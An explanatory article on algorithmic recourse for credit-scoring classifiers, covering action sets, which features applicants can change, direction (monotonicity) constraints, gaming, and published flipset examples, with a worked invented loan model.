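# Which features a person can change, and at what cost: action sets, feasibility constraints and monotonicity in algorithmic recourse

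## The recourse problem: a fixed model, a set of actions and a cost

Algorithmic recourse is the study of what people can do when a machine-learning model makes an unfavourable decision about them. The usual cases are loans, job interviews, insurance and public services. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features they can act on, such as income but not age. A loan applicant without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender keeps the model, whatever they do. Ustun and colleagues point out that even a simple, fully transparent scoring formula can leave some people unable to gain approval, because it depends on features they cannot change.

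Whether a person has recourse, and how hard it is to use, therefore depends on the model, the changes open to that person, and the cost of each change. The model does not include the changes or their costs, so someone has to specify them separately.

### A model that scores applicants

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" (written +1) and "deny" (−1). Its inputs are features, the recorded facts about a person, which together form a list x. Many classifiers turn the features into a single number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum, found by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results.

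Take an invented lender whose model uses three features:

score = 3 − 0.5 × debt + 1 × savings account − 1 × degree level

Debt is in thousands of dollars. The savings account counts as 1 if the applicant has one and 0 if not. Degree level is 0 for no degree, 1 for a first degree and 2 for a postgraduate one. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with $8,000 of debt, no savings account and a first degree scores 3 − 4 + 0 − 1 = −2, so the lender rejects the application.

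The minus sign in front of the degree level is deliberate. In this model a higher degree lowers the score, so losing a degree would raise it. A lender is unlikely to choose such a weight by hand, but a fitting procedure chooses whatever weights match the past records, and the recourse problem treats the resulting model as fixed.

The threshold is a separate choice from the weights and matters just as much to the applicant. Ustun and colleagues note that a model can provide recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter one. The highest score this applicant could reach is 3, with no debt, a savings account and their degree. If the lender required 4, the applicant would have no recourse.

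### Explanations and recommendations

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two similar-sounding questions that a person refused a loan can ask. Roughly, the first is what profile would have got them the loan, and the second is what actions would have led them to that profile.

A counterfactual explanation lists some features of a person's profile and the values that would have produced a different output had everything else stayed constant. Ideally, it changes those values as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it as something a lender could give to everyone without disclosing or explaining how the model works inside. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused the loan because of an annual income of £30,000, and that £45,000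 would have led to an offer. Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time.

An explanation can serve the first two uses and be worthless for the third, as one of their own experiments illustrates. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. For each of five students, they then computed the nearest profile with an exactly average prediction. The network had placed two Black students below average. The nearest such profile for each was white, with an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28.0 for one student and 35.8 instead of 28.5 for the other. A student could use this result to challenge the decision, since it reveals that the prediction depends on race, but it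 is useless as advice because students can't change their race. Wachter and colleagues say the choice of explanation should depend partly on whether a feature can be changed, but their search procedure contains no rule about it.

Ustun and colleagues built that rule into their method, which searches only over changes that a given person can make. It produces a list of recommendations, which they call a flipset, and each row is a separate way to flip the decision. In their hypothetical example, an applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

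Ustun and colleagues also criticise Wachter and colleagues' method because it can tell people to change what they cannot change, and the law-school results support this. Their second criticism is that the method treats a change as feasible only if the training data contain it. This does not fit the procedure that Wachter and colleagues describe, in which a numerical optimiser moves the features freely. Before they forced race to be 0 or 1, the optimiser returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which no student's record contains. Even so, Ustun and colleagues are right that the method's failure to find a workable change does not prove that none exists, because an optimiser of this kind can settle on a solution that is only locally best. For linear classifiers, their own method can prove that no workable change exists, using integer programming (exact search over discrete choices).

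Much of the research described as recourse provides only explanations. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers and found that the vast majority compute profiles but not the actions that would lead to them. They attribute this to the extra assumptions needed to recommend actions.

The law, too, mostly requires explanations. In the United States, Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. Under the rule's current text, in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the applicant is entitled to specific reasons, including the principal ones, and a lender cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but a lender can give "length of residence"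 as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Neither text requires a reason that the applicant can change. The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars about these notices, one of them on complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes it describes in *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination and special lending programmes. European law goes further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but the Court held that it does, and that the right covers the procedure and principles actually applied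 to her data. Giving her a formula does not satisfy that right, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might. The Court tied the right mainly to contesting the decision and did not require a list of steps she could take. Colorado will add a different remedy on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct mistakes.

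### The optimisation problem

Ustun and colleagues put the search for a recommendation in this form:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the classifier and x holds the person's current features. An action a lists one change per feature, with a zero for each feature the person leaves alone, so x + a is the profile after the change. The action set A(x) contains every action open to a person with features x. The cost function gives each action a number representing the effort it demands. The problem is to find the least costly action in A(x) that would turn the refusal into an approval.

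The formulation assumes that the lender will still be using the same model and threshold when the applicant comes back, because the f that produced the refusal also appears in the constraint. This may not hold, since paying off debt can take a year or more and lenders update their models. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could either freeze the model for that individual or promise by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. Karimi and colleagues describe a broader version of the same assumption, that the world is stationary, so whatever would have worked in the past will work now.

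The expression x + a assumes that every feature moves by exactly the amount in the action and that nothing else moves with it. But a change of career that raises income may alter other features on the application too. Karimi and colleagues therefore replace x + a with the output of a causal model, in which acting on one feature can shift others. Even without causal links, other features can change while a person follows the advice. Ustun and colleagues warn that a flipset lists only the features to change, so an applicant may carry out every item and still fail after altering a feature that the list left out. For example, the invented lender's applicant could cut debt by $4,000, which is just enough, and finish a postgraduate degree in the meantime. The new score would be 3 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −1, another refusal.

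The action set is written as a function of x because what people can do depends on where they start. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot later give it back. If the set is too generous, the solver may recommend something impossible. If it is too narrow, a person will seem to have no recourse when they do. For features such as income, Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits. A person who could get a loan only by raising their income from $50,000 a year to $1 million would then count as having recourse, but the enormous cost would show that the change is unrealistic. This is a reasonable way to catch drastic changes, but it misses impossible changes that are numerically small.

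Ustun and colleagues place few requirements on the cost function. Making no change must have zero cost, and making a change larger must never reduce its cost. They leave open how a thousand dollars of debt compares with a new bank account. Karimi and colleagues caution against treating cost as the distance between the old profile and the new one, because distance is usually the same in both directions, while saving $500 is harder than spending it.

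If any permitted action leads to the desired prediction, the solution is the one with the lowest cost. If none does, the problem is infeasible, and the model provides no recourse to anyone with features x, assuming the action set correctly describes what they can change.

### The loan example worked through

The invented lender's applicant needs two more points. Each $1,000 off the debt adds half a point, a savings account adds one, and each degree level lost adds one. Suppose that the cost of an action is the plain sum of the absolute changes, with debt counted in thousands of dollars. Three of the actions that bring the score to exactly 0 are these:

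| Action | Change in (debt, account, degree) | New score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut debt by $4,000 | (−4, 0, 0) | 3 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| Open an account and cut debt by $2,000 | (−2, +1, 0) | 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 |
| Open an account and drop a degree level | (0, +1, −1) | 3 − 4 + 1 − 0 = 0 | 2 |

The third row, opening a savings account and lowering the applicant's degree level, has the lowest cost even though it is impossible. No other action can have a lower cost, because no unit of change adds more than one point and the applicant needs two. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem as stated doesn't restrict the actions. Once the action set includes the rule that the change in degree level must be zero or more, the third row is excluded and the answer becomes the second row, at a cost of 3.

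Changing the cost function is not a reliable substitute for putting the rule in the action set. Counting debt in tens of thousands of dollars would reduce the first row's cost to 0.4, the lowest of the three, but only because of the choice of units. Setting the cost of losing a degree level at 100 gives a sensible answer here, because the applicant has other ways to reach 0. But suppose again that the lender asks for a score of 4. The only profile that reaches it has no debt, a savings account and no degree, so the solver would return that profile's action at a cost of 8 + 1 + 100 = 109, as if it were difficult but possible. With the rule in the action set, the solver would correctly report that the applicant has no recourse.

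## Which features a person can change

The invented lender's action set needed only one rule, that a degree level cannot fall. The credit datasets used in recourse research have between ten and about forty features, and someone has to decide whether applicants can change each feature. Researchers have disagreed about the same feature in the same dataset. Some of these disagreements are about facts, and others are about what a lender may reasonably ask of people.

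### Classes of features

Ustun and colleagues classify features by the action set A_j(x), which contains the changes to feature j that are open to a person with features x. The feature is immutable if A_j(x) = {0}, meaning that the person can only leave it unchanged. It is conditionally immutable if this is true for some people but not others. Having a doctorate is an example, since it is immutable only for people who already have one.

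A credit score does not fit this scheme well. Applicants cannot simply raise it, but it does move when they pay their debts on time. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore use three classes:

- An actionable feature is one that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance.
- A mutable but non-actionable feature, such as a credit score, changes only as a result of other changes.
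- An immutable feature, such as race, cannot change at all, whatever else the person does.

The distinction between non-actionable and immutable features matters only because features influence one another. If every feature moved independently, as the expression x + a assumes, a person could change a credit score only by acting on it directly, so a non-actionable feature would also be immutable.

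Many actionable features can change only under certain conditions. Karimi and colleagues point out that a condition can concern the value of the feature itself or of other features, either before or after the change. For example, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, which is a condition on another feature's current value. A patient may be able to have heart surgery only once medication has controlled their blood pressure, which is a condition on another feature's later value.

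These divisions are older than research on recourse. Around 2000, data-mining researchers studying action rules, which describe changes that would move a case from one category to another, already separated stable attributes from flexible ones. In 2016, Lash and colleagues separated features that can change directly from those that change only indirectly, which is close to the distinction between actionable and merely mutable features. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that the data-mining researchers mainly looked for actions that would increase profit or serve some other business objective, whereas recourse is for the person affected by the decision.

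Age is a hard case for all these schemes because people can't change it directly, but it rises if they wait. Ustun and colleagues treat it as immutable. In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) do not let people change it directly, but it rises when a related feature does, such as years at the current address. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera count it as actionable, though only upwards. In one of their examples, a model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower. The advice from a method that ignored causal links was to wait six years, while the advice from their own method was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. Both recommendations treat waiting as an action with a cost, and an action set that held age fixed would rule out both.

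### Reachable profiles and typical profiles

Many recourse methods also test the changed profile for plausibility, or how typical it is of the data. According to the survey by Karimi and colleagues, some methods only check that each value lies within its feature's allowed range. Others look for profiles where the data are dense, or that match or resemble a real record. None of these tests shows that a particular person can reach the profile.

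The survey illustrates the difference with a Middle Eastern doctoral student whom the United States refused a visa for a conference. Students with the same field and academic record but a different birthplace may well have received visas. Their profile is typical, but this student cannot change birthplace to match it. The opposite case would be a hypothetical 68-year-old who completes a first degree and opens a first savings account. A lender's records will contain hardly anyone like that, but nothing prevents the person from doing both.

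A recommendation is useless if the person cannot act on it. One that leads to an unusual profile may still work, although the model's prediction is less reliable because the training data contain few similar people. Requiring plausibility can therefore rule out workable recommendations, especially for people with few options. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) found that the fewer features people could change, the less typical the profiles they could still reach, so a strict plausibility requirement left more of them without any recommendation.

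### Three grounds for leaving a feature out

The simplest reason to exclude a feature is that the person cannot change it. Whether they can is a factual question, but the answer can depend on how the lender defines the feature. In data on 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced a lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest that the lender could instead record whether the person had defaulted recently, so that a default would stop counting after a time.

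Leaving immutable features out of the advice can also mislead applicants about the reasons for a decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that an explanation listing only what is easy to change might conceal that the decision depended largely on race. Applicants might then believe that the outcome had been under their control.

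Some features can be changed, but nobody should ask a person to change them. A single applicant can marry, yet Ustun and colleagues say that marital status should not count as actionable. The number of children is a similar case, but they treat it inconsistently. They hold the number of dependants fixed in one credit dataset, but in another, German Credit, they let applicants change the number of people they are liable to support.

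Excluding a feature for this reason changes what a fixed prediction means. If an applicant could get a loan only by marrying, an audit that excluded marital status would report that they had no recourse, even though they could marry and reverse the decision. That result is a sensible judgment of the model, but it doesn't describe everything the applicant could do.

Marital status needs a different rule from race. Karimi and colleagues require that when a feature is immutable, everything that causally influences it must also stay fixed. This makes sense if the feature cannot change. But if marital status were classed as immutable in a causal model where income affects whether people marry, the rule would exclude any advice to earn more. It would be better to class marital status as mutable but non-actionable, so that the advice never targets it but it can still change.

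The remaining ground is that a change would move the score without improving the outcome that the score predicts. Researchers call this gaming. The flipsets that Ustun and colleagues published contain examples. One, for a 28-year-old applicant, includes raising the number of times the applicant has been 60 to 89 days late with a payment from zero to one, because the fitted model happened to give such delays a positive weight. Another, for a woman in the German Credit dataset, combines a smaller, shorter loan with getting a telephone. The telephone accounts for about a quarter of the increase in her score, by the model's published weights.

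### Improving the outcome or only the score

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recourse should change the real outcome (improvement), not just the model's prediction (acceptance). In their example, a hospital uses a model based partly on symptoms to estimate whether visitors without a recent test certificate have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is just as likely to be infected as before. Vaccination reduces the risk of infection.

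The hospital could make the model rely less on symptoms, but symptoms are good predictors of infection, so the model might become less accurate. König and colleagues change the recommendations instead. In simplified notation, their method solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as being free of infection or repaying a loan, and γ is a chosen level of confidence, say 90%. The search can consider only features that cause the outcome, which rules out actions that treat a symptom rather than the infection, such as taking cough drops.

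Estimating this probability requires causal knowledge. With a full causal model, the method can use everything recorded about the individual, including their current symptoms. If researchers know only which features influence which others, the method estimates the effect for a group of people who are similar in features that the action does not affect. For vaccination, the group could be everyone with the same postcode.

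The problem no longer includes the condition f(x + a) = +1. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. König and colleagues object that this would withhold useful advice whenever an action improved the outcome but not the current model's prediction. They would rather redesign the model so that its prediction improves too.

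They argue that improvement benefits both the lender and the applicant. A lender that guarantees approval for changes that improve nothing has made, in their words, "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, the applicant may make every requested change and still be rejected under a new model.

For example, suppose the invented lender's past applicants with a savings account repaid more often only because careful people tend to open one. If the lender advises every rejected applicant to open an account, careless borrowers will have accounts too. Having an account will no longer distinguish careful borrowers from careless ones, the next model will give it less weight, and some applicants who followed the advice will be rejected again.

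Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study this cycle mathematically, using dummy credit-card accounts as an example of gaming. In their model, a lender recommends actions, people carry them out, and the lender retrains on the changed data. They prove that, under standard assumptions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes are costly enough. In their experiments on credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate features that do not affect the outcome.

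König and colleagues' own analysis contradicts their further claim that any accurate classifier will approve a person who has improved. The individual version of their method uses the person's features from before the action, whereas an ordinary predictor uses only the new ones, so even the best such predictor can miss an improvement that the method forecast correctly. Competition is another obstacle. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that when people compete for limited places, widespread use of recourse can change the acceptance threshold even if the scoring model stays the same. An applicant could then become a better borrower and still not be approved.

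The opposing view is that people are owed recourse against the model the lender actually uses. This fits Ustun and colleagues' definition of recourse, which refers to a fixed model and not to the true outcome. They warn, however, that helping a likely defaulter get a loan could cause harm, and they suggest filtering a flipset to keep the actions that are also likely to improve repayment. But they note that, despite the risk of gaming, American law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show people how to change their scores.

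People whom the model misjudges are a good reason to take this view seriously. One of the German Credit flipsets is for a man recorded in the data as a good customer, although the model gave him only a 32.1% chance of being one. He only needed the model to approve him, and one item in his flipset combined a smaller, shorter loan with a telephone. A ban on gaming would remove the telephone from his options and leave the model's mistake in place. However, a lender cannot tell in advance which of the people it refuses are good customers like him. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when a predictor performs a morally questionable task.

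The case for excluding gaming is stronger for advice than for audits. Advice that leads to real improvement protects applicants from loans they cannot repay and from effort that the next model will not reward. But an audit that checks whether a model leaves people without recourse will wrongly count some applicants as stuck if it excludes gaming. Other audits need gaming in the action set. For uses such as content moderation, Kothari and colleagues propose testing a model with the actions that would let people evade it. For credit scores, Ustun and colleagues suggest calculating the cost of recourse twice, first through features that affect creditworthiness and then with actions that also alter an easily manipulated feature, such as social media presence. The difference would show how strongly the model rewards manipulation.

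### From features to actions

Barocas and colleagues argue that features often do not correspond neatly to actions, although we have so far treated each change to a feature as something a person could do. For example, a person could increase their income by asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job, and these can have different effects on the rest of the application.

Their example involves income and length of employment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender gives one point for every $5,000 of income and one for every six months in the current job, and an applicant needs one more point. The lender tells the applicant to earn $5,000 more or stay another six months. If the applicant has been in the job for two years and leaves for one that pays $5,000 more, they gain one point for income but lose four for time in the job, and end up three points worse off. If they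 instead stay three months and get a $2,500 raise, they gain half a point for each, which is enough, even though they have done neither of the things the lender listed.

Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a special case of this gap. A lender that recommends a change usually has a particular way of making it in mind, but the applicant may find another. A bank balance, the standard example of an actionable feature, can rise because the applicant saves more or, as Karimi and colleagues mention, because the applicant borrows from family. The balance rises either way, but borrowed money may not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Sorting features into causal and non-causal ones therefore cannot exclude all gaming, because whether a change is gaming can depend on how the person makes it.

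Someone has to decide which actions the features represent, how difficult those actions are and how they affect other features. The lender can usually make these decisions, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives it a new kind of power over the applicant. For example, a counterfactual explanation has to aim at a loan with a particular interest rate, and the lender could choose the rate that maximises its own profit. An applicant who followed the advice might get an expensive loan and never learn that different changes would have led to a cheaper one.

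A lender with good intentions still has to guess what would suit the applicant. It might recommend staying in a job to build up length of employment, without knowing that the applicant wants to leave for one with better health insurance. To avoid such mistakes, it could collect information about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would be invading people's privacy in order to respect their choices. They acknowledge that people willingly give lawyers private information in exchange for advice. But lawyers have a duty to act in the client's interest, which lenders generally lack.

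A lender could offer several options, or a tool for trying out different changes, so that applicants can use their own knowledge of their lives to choose. But the more the lender reveals, the easier it becomes to reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Budde and colleagues propose asking people which features they can change before generating any advice. This reduces the guesswork, but people can choose only from features the system already treats as generally changeable, so whoever writes that list still partly decides which changes are considered.

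### The disagreement over German Credit

German Credit shows how much these decisions vary in practice. Budde and colleagues used artificial data modelled on it, and the other three groups used the dataset itself. They made these choices:

| Researchers | Loan amount | Loan duration | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Karimi and colleagues | Can change | Changes only through other features | Can rise |
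| Kothari and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Changes only through other features |
| Budde and colleagues | Can change | Can change | Not actionable |

There is a good case for letting the loan amount change, because applicants choose it and can alter it more easily than almost anything else on the form. But the amount is also what they are applying for. Under the German Credit flipset that recommends a telephone, the woman would request $912 over 7 months instead of $7,432 over 36, about an eighth of the money. If she needed the full sum to buy a car, approval for $912 would not let her buy it.

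Budde and colleagues take a position between the two. They treat the loan amount as changeable in general, but argue against assuming that everyone can change it or their income. One applicant may manage with a smaller loan, while another needs a fixed sum.

Whether an audit treats loan amount and duration as changeable can alter its conclusion. If both are fixed, the audit may find that an applicant has no recourse when a more modest request would have succeeded. Allowing them to change may lead it to count someone as having recourse when the only loan available to them is too small to be useful.

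Kothari and colleagues' general reply to such disagreements is that an audit can rely on constraints that nobody disputes. They distinguish inherent constraints, which apply to everyone, from personal ones, which depend on an individual's circumstances. An analyst can find inherent constraints in the dataset's documentation, such as the rule that a person cannot be both married and single. An applicant who cannot work longer hours because of a sick parent has a personal constraint, which only the applicant can supply.

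Adding a restriction can only remove actions from the action set. If no action works under the inherent constraints alone, none will work once the person's own limits are added, so a finding that someone has no recourse holds whatever their circumstances. A finding that they do have recourse is less secure, because they may be unable to take the action that works. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that an audit based only on inherent constraints can flag a model as harmful but cannot certify it as safe.

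This argument is sound, but their German Credit action set does not fully follow it. They describe their constraints as indisputable and give four examples: physical limits, the way the data encode a feature, certain causal effects, and a ban on changing protected attributes. The action set also prevents applicants from asking for a smaller or shorter loan. That rule fits none of the four examples, and the other researchers' choices show that it is open to dispute. Some applicants counted in their audit as having no recourse might have it if they could change the loan terms.

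When people disagree about constraints, Ustun and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with only those that everyone accepts, to see whether the conclusion changes. For German Credit, that would mean letting the loan amount and duration vary. If some applicants still had no recourse, it would be much harder to blame the disputed constraints. But the same procedure would also let the number of people an applicant supports vary, because Ustun and colleagues allow it to change, so not everyone accepts a constraint that fixes it. Removing disputed constraints works well when the dispute is about what applicants can do, but when it is about what anyone should ask of them, the procedure can put back into the action set a change that no lender should recommend.

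## Changes allowed in one direction only

Some features can change in only one direction. An applicant can gain a degree but not lose one, and can grow older but not younger. The action set represents this with a direction constraint on a_j, the change to feature j. The constraint is a_j ≥ 0 if the feature can only increase, or a_j ≤ 0 if it can only decrease. Both constraints allow a_j = 0, which leaves the feature unchanged.

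*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) treats a direction constraint as a special case of a range constraint. Education must stay between its present level and the maximum, and debt between zero and its present amount.

In the invented lender's case, banning changes to a lower degree raised the minimum cost from 2 to 3, while banning an increase in debt would have had no effect. Both rules look equally reasonable, but because of the model, only the first changes the result.

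### Three meanings of "monotonicity"

Researchers usually call a direction constraint a monotonicity constraint. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, use the term for features that an applicant can change only in a prescribed direction. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, uses it for a requirement on the model, for example that the predicted risk of default must never fall as the debt-to-income ratio rises. Neither constraint implies the other, since a degree is permanent whether the model adds or subtracts points for it.

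A model is monotone in a feature if moving that feature in one direction, called the favourable direction, never lowers the score when all other features stay fixed. Every linear classifier is monotone in every feature, because each weight has a single sign. The invented lender's model is monotone in degree level, but its favourable direction is towards lower degrees. Monotonicity alone therefore does not make a model sensible. Someone also has to decide which direction should be favourable and constrain the model to match.

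Cost can also be monotone, meaning that making a change larger never lowers its cost. Ustun and colleagues impose this condition, which concerns the size of a change and not its direction. In the loan example, if cost is the plain sum of absolute changes, losing a degree costs exactly as much as gaining one.

### Why a feature may move only one way

Some direction constraints follow from time or logic. Age only increases, a record of whether someone has ever defaulted can change from no to yes but not back, and a person with a doctorate keeps it. These are inherent constraints in Kothari and colleagues' sense, although a lender can sometimes remove one by redefining the feature, for example by recording only recent defaults.

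Other constraints rule out changes that people can make but a lender should hardly recommend, such as borrowing more, earning less or paying a bill late. Barocas and colleagues discuss the common view that an explanation should never tell someone to earn less. They doubt that a real credit model would learn to favour lower incomes, or that anyone would allow it to. But they find the example useful because it shows that a change can be rational for someone whose only goal is to satisfy the model and irrational for someone who has other goals too.

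The two kinds of reason can justify opposite constraints on the same feature. A borrower can't undo a late payment, so a count of late payments can only rise until old ones drop out of the period the lender looks at. But the advice should only lower the count, because it should never recommend paying late. An action set with both constraints keeps the count fixed, at least until old late payments drop out.

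Constraints based on time or logic rarely cause disagreement. Those based on judgement are harder to write down correctly, because a change that is bad for most people can be good for some.

A rule that applicants may only reduce their number of credit lines suits someone with too many cards, such as Ustun and colleagues' hypothetical applicant who would go from five to three. But they also note that young adults often lack the credit history to qualify for loans. A first credit card may be the obvious way to start one, and the rule forbids it. A better rule would let the number of credit lines rise from zero to one but otherwise only fall. Ustun and colleagues' action set for the Give Me Some Credit data has no such rule, and one of their flipsets includes an increase from 11 open credit lines and loans to 12.

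Most employees can cut their working hours, though this usually lowers their income. In the United States, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a lender to consider the amount of an income and how likely it is to continue, but not to discount it because it comes from part-time work. Few people would cut their hours just to please a lender, but some might do so to finish a degree that the lender also values. A rule that income may only rise would exclude that whole plan. For a means-tested benefit, which requires a low income, the rule would exclude the change that could make a person eligible. Deciding whether to mention that change to someone who is already thinking of working less to look after a parent requires more than technical judgment. Barocas and colleagues regard such decisions as paternalistic, even when the motive is good.

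Two sensible direction rules can together give a wrong answer when a degree adds debt. Suppose a different invented lender gives six points for a postgraduate degree and takes away half a point for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant could take a master's degree that would add $10,000 to their debt, for a net gain of one point. If education may only rise and debt may only fall, the action set excludes this feasible plan but includes getting the degree with no new debt, which the applicant cannot do. No direction constraint on a single feature can fix this, because the debt comes with the degree.

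### When a direction constraint changes the answer

It is possible to prove that many direction constraints make no difference. The argument needs three assumptions about a feature j:

- The person can cancel the change to j and keep all their other changes. This holds if every constraint in the action set is separable.
- With the other changes held still, a larger change to j costs more.
- The model is monotone in j.

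Under these assumptions, a cheapest action that leads to approval never moves j in the unfavourable direction.

To see why, let the favourable direction be up, and suppose that some minimum-cost action a has a_j < 0. Let a′ be the same action with the change to j set to zero. By the first assumption, the person can carry out a′. The profiles x + a and x + a′ differ only in feature j, which is higher in x + a′, so the score there is at least as high and the lender still approves. But a′ costs less because it leaves j unchanged, so a was not a minimum-cost action.

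Ustun and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that a larger change never costs *less*. Then a′ might cost the same as a, so it follows only that at least one lowest-cost action avoids the unfavourable move. The solver may return another that includes it. This can happen with the cost function they propose for audits, which counts only the largest shift in any one feature. If an applicant has to shift their debt by 25 percentiles of the population, an unnecessary shift of 10 percentiles in another feature adds nothing to the cost.

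Their solver already uses similar reasoning to save time, discarding any change whose direction doesn't match the sign of the feature's weight. This is safe as long as the features can change separately. In the master's course example, the solver would discard the rise in debt, and if the action set correctly tied the debt to the degree, it would wrongly discard the degree too.

This result explains why the two rules differ in the loan example. The invented lender's model has a weight of −0.5 on debt, so a ban on higher debt removes only actions that the solver would never select. The weight on degree level is −1, so a ban on a lower degree removes the only changes to degree level that would raise the score. More generally, when the three assumptions hold, a direction constraint matters only if it rules out the direction that raises the score.

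That can happen because the model has learned a counterintuitive sign, as with the degree, or because the sign is sensible but the feature can't change in the direction that would help. For example, a model that takes points away for ever having defaulted would give a higher score if that feature changed from yes to no. Without a constraint, the solver might recommend that the applicant erase the default. With one, the feature can still change, but only in a direction that doesn't help, so it is effectively immutable for recourse.

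This also helps with the disagreement over whether to treat age as fixed or as something that can only rise. The choice can affect the lowest-cost action if the model gives older applicants higher scores, but not if it gives them lower scores and features change separately. In the model that Ustun and colleagues trained on all ages in the Give Me Some Credit data, each additional year of age adds 0.038 to the score, while having one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late adds 0.508. An applicant would have to age about 13 years to gain as much as from having one fewer late payment. Treating age as fixed excludes this option, though few applicants would want to wait that long.

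The proof applies to lowest-cost actions, but some methods optimize for other goals. DiCE, an earlier method, searches for a set of suggestions that differ from one another, so it may keep an unhelpful change because it adds variety. Sabu and colleagues measured the share of DiCE's suggestions that respected the rules on immutable features and directions of change. It was 63.8% on Give Me Some Credit, 43.1% on Adult (census data used to predict income) and 0.4% on German Credit. These figures combine both kinds of violation, so they do not show how many suggestions moved a feature the wrong way. The other three methods compared, including Sabu and colleagues' own, enforce the rules during the search, and all of their suggestions complied.

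A similar problem arises when a method picks its suggestion from real records, as one version of ElliCE does. The nearest approved record may belong to someone with less education than the applicant, and the method cannot correct that one feature because the result might no longer match a real record. Turbal and colleagues therefore remove the records that break the rules before searching.

### The flipset that recommends paying late

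The clearest published example of a perverse sign is the flipset for a 28-year-old that includes an extra late payment. Ustun and colleagues used the Give Me Some Credit data, which cover 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would avoid financial distress over the next two years. They trained one logistic regression (a linear model of probability) on borrowers of all ages, and another after removing everyone under 35. Three of the ten features count late payments, and the models gave them these weights:

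| Number of payments that were late by | All ages | Without under-35s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 days | −0.508 | −0.342 |
| 60 to 89 days | +0.852 | +0.337 |
| 90 days or more | −0.374 | −0.220 |

A higher score is better, and both models raise the score for payments 60 to 89 days late. The action set let all three counts move up or down, so the solver could recommend the extra late payment.

The flipset also lists a fall from one to zero in the number of payments 30 to 59 days late. The two changes would happen together if a borrower already a month behind left the bill unpaid for another month. Under the all-ages model, that would add 0.508 + 0.852 = 1.360 to the score.

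This odd weight probably arises because the three counts tend to be high for the same people, not because paying late makes people safer borrowers. The fitting procedure can then penalize one count too heavily and correct for it with another. The predictions may be reasonable on average even though the individual weights make no sense. The paper's German Credit model also has an odd weight, +0.219 on having missed payments, and its action set likewise lets that feature change.

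A rule that late-payment counts may only fall would remove the bad advice but leave the model unchanged, so a borrower who paid two months late would still gain points. The rule would also hide the fault from the applicant, who is among the people most likely to notice it.

Given this proof, an auditor could use direction constraints without hiding such faults by solving the problem twice, with and without a constraint that rests on judgement. If the features can change separately, and the constraint raises the minimum cost or leaves someone with no recourse, the model must somewhere favour the forbidden direction. The auditor can then report this to whoever maintains the model, while applicants see only the constrained advice.

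### Going further than the advice

A recommendation usually sets a target, but people seldom hit it exactly. Someone told to cut their debt by $4,000 might cut it by $5,000. Under the invented lender's linear model, the extra cut does no harm, since the new score is 3 − 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, above the 0 they needed.

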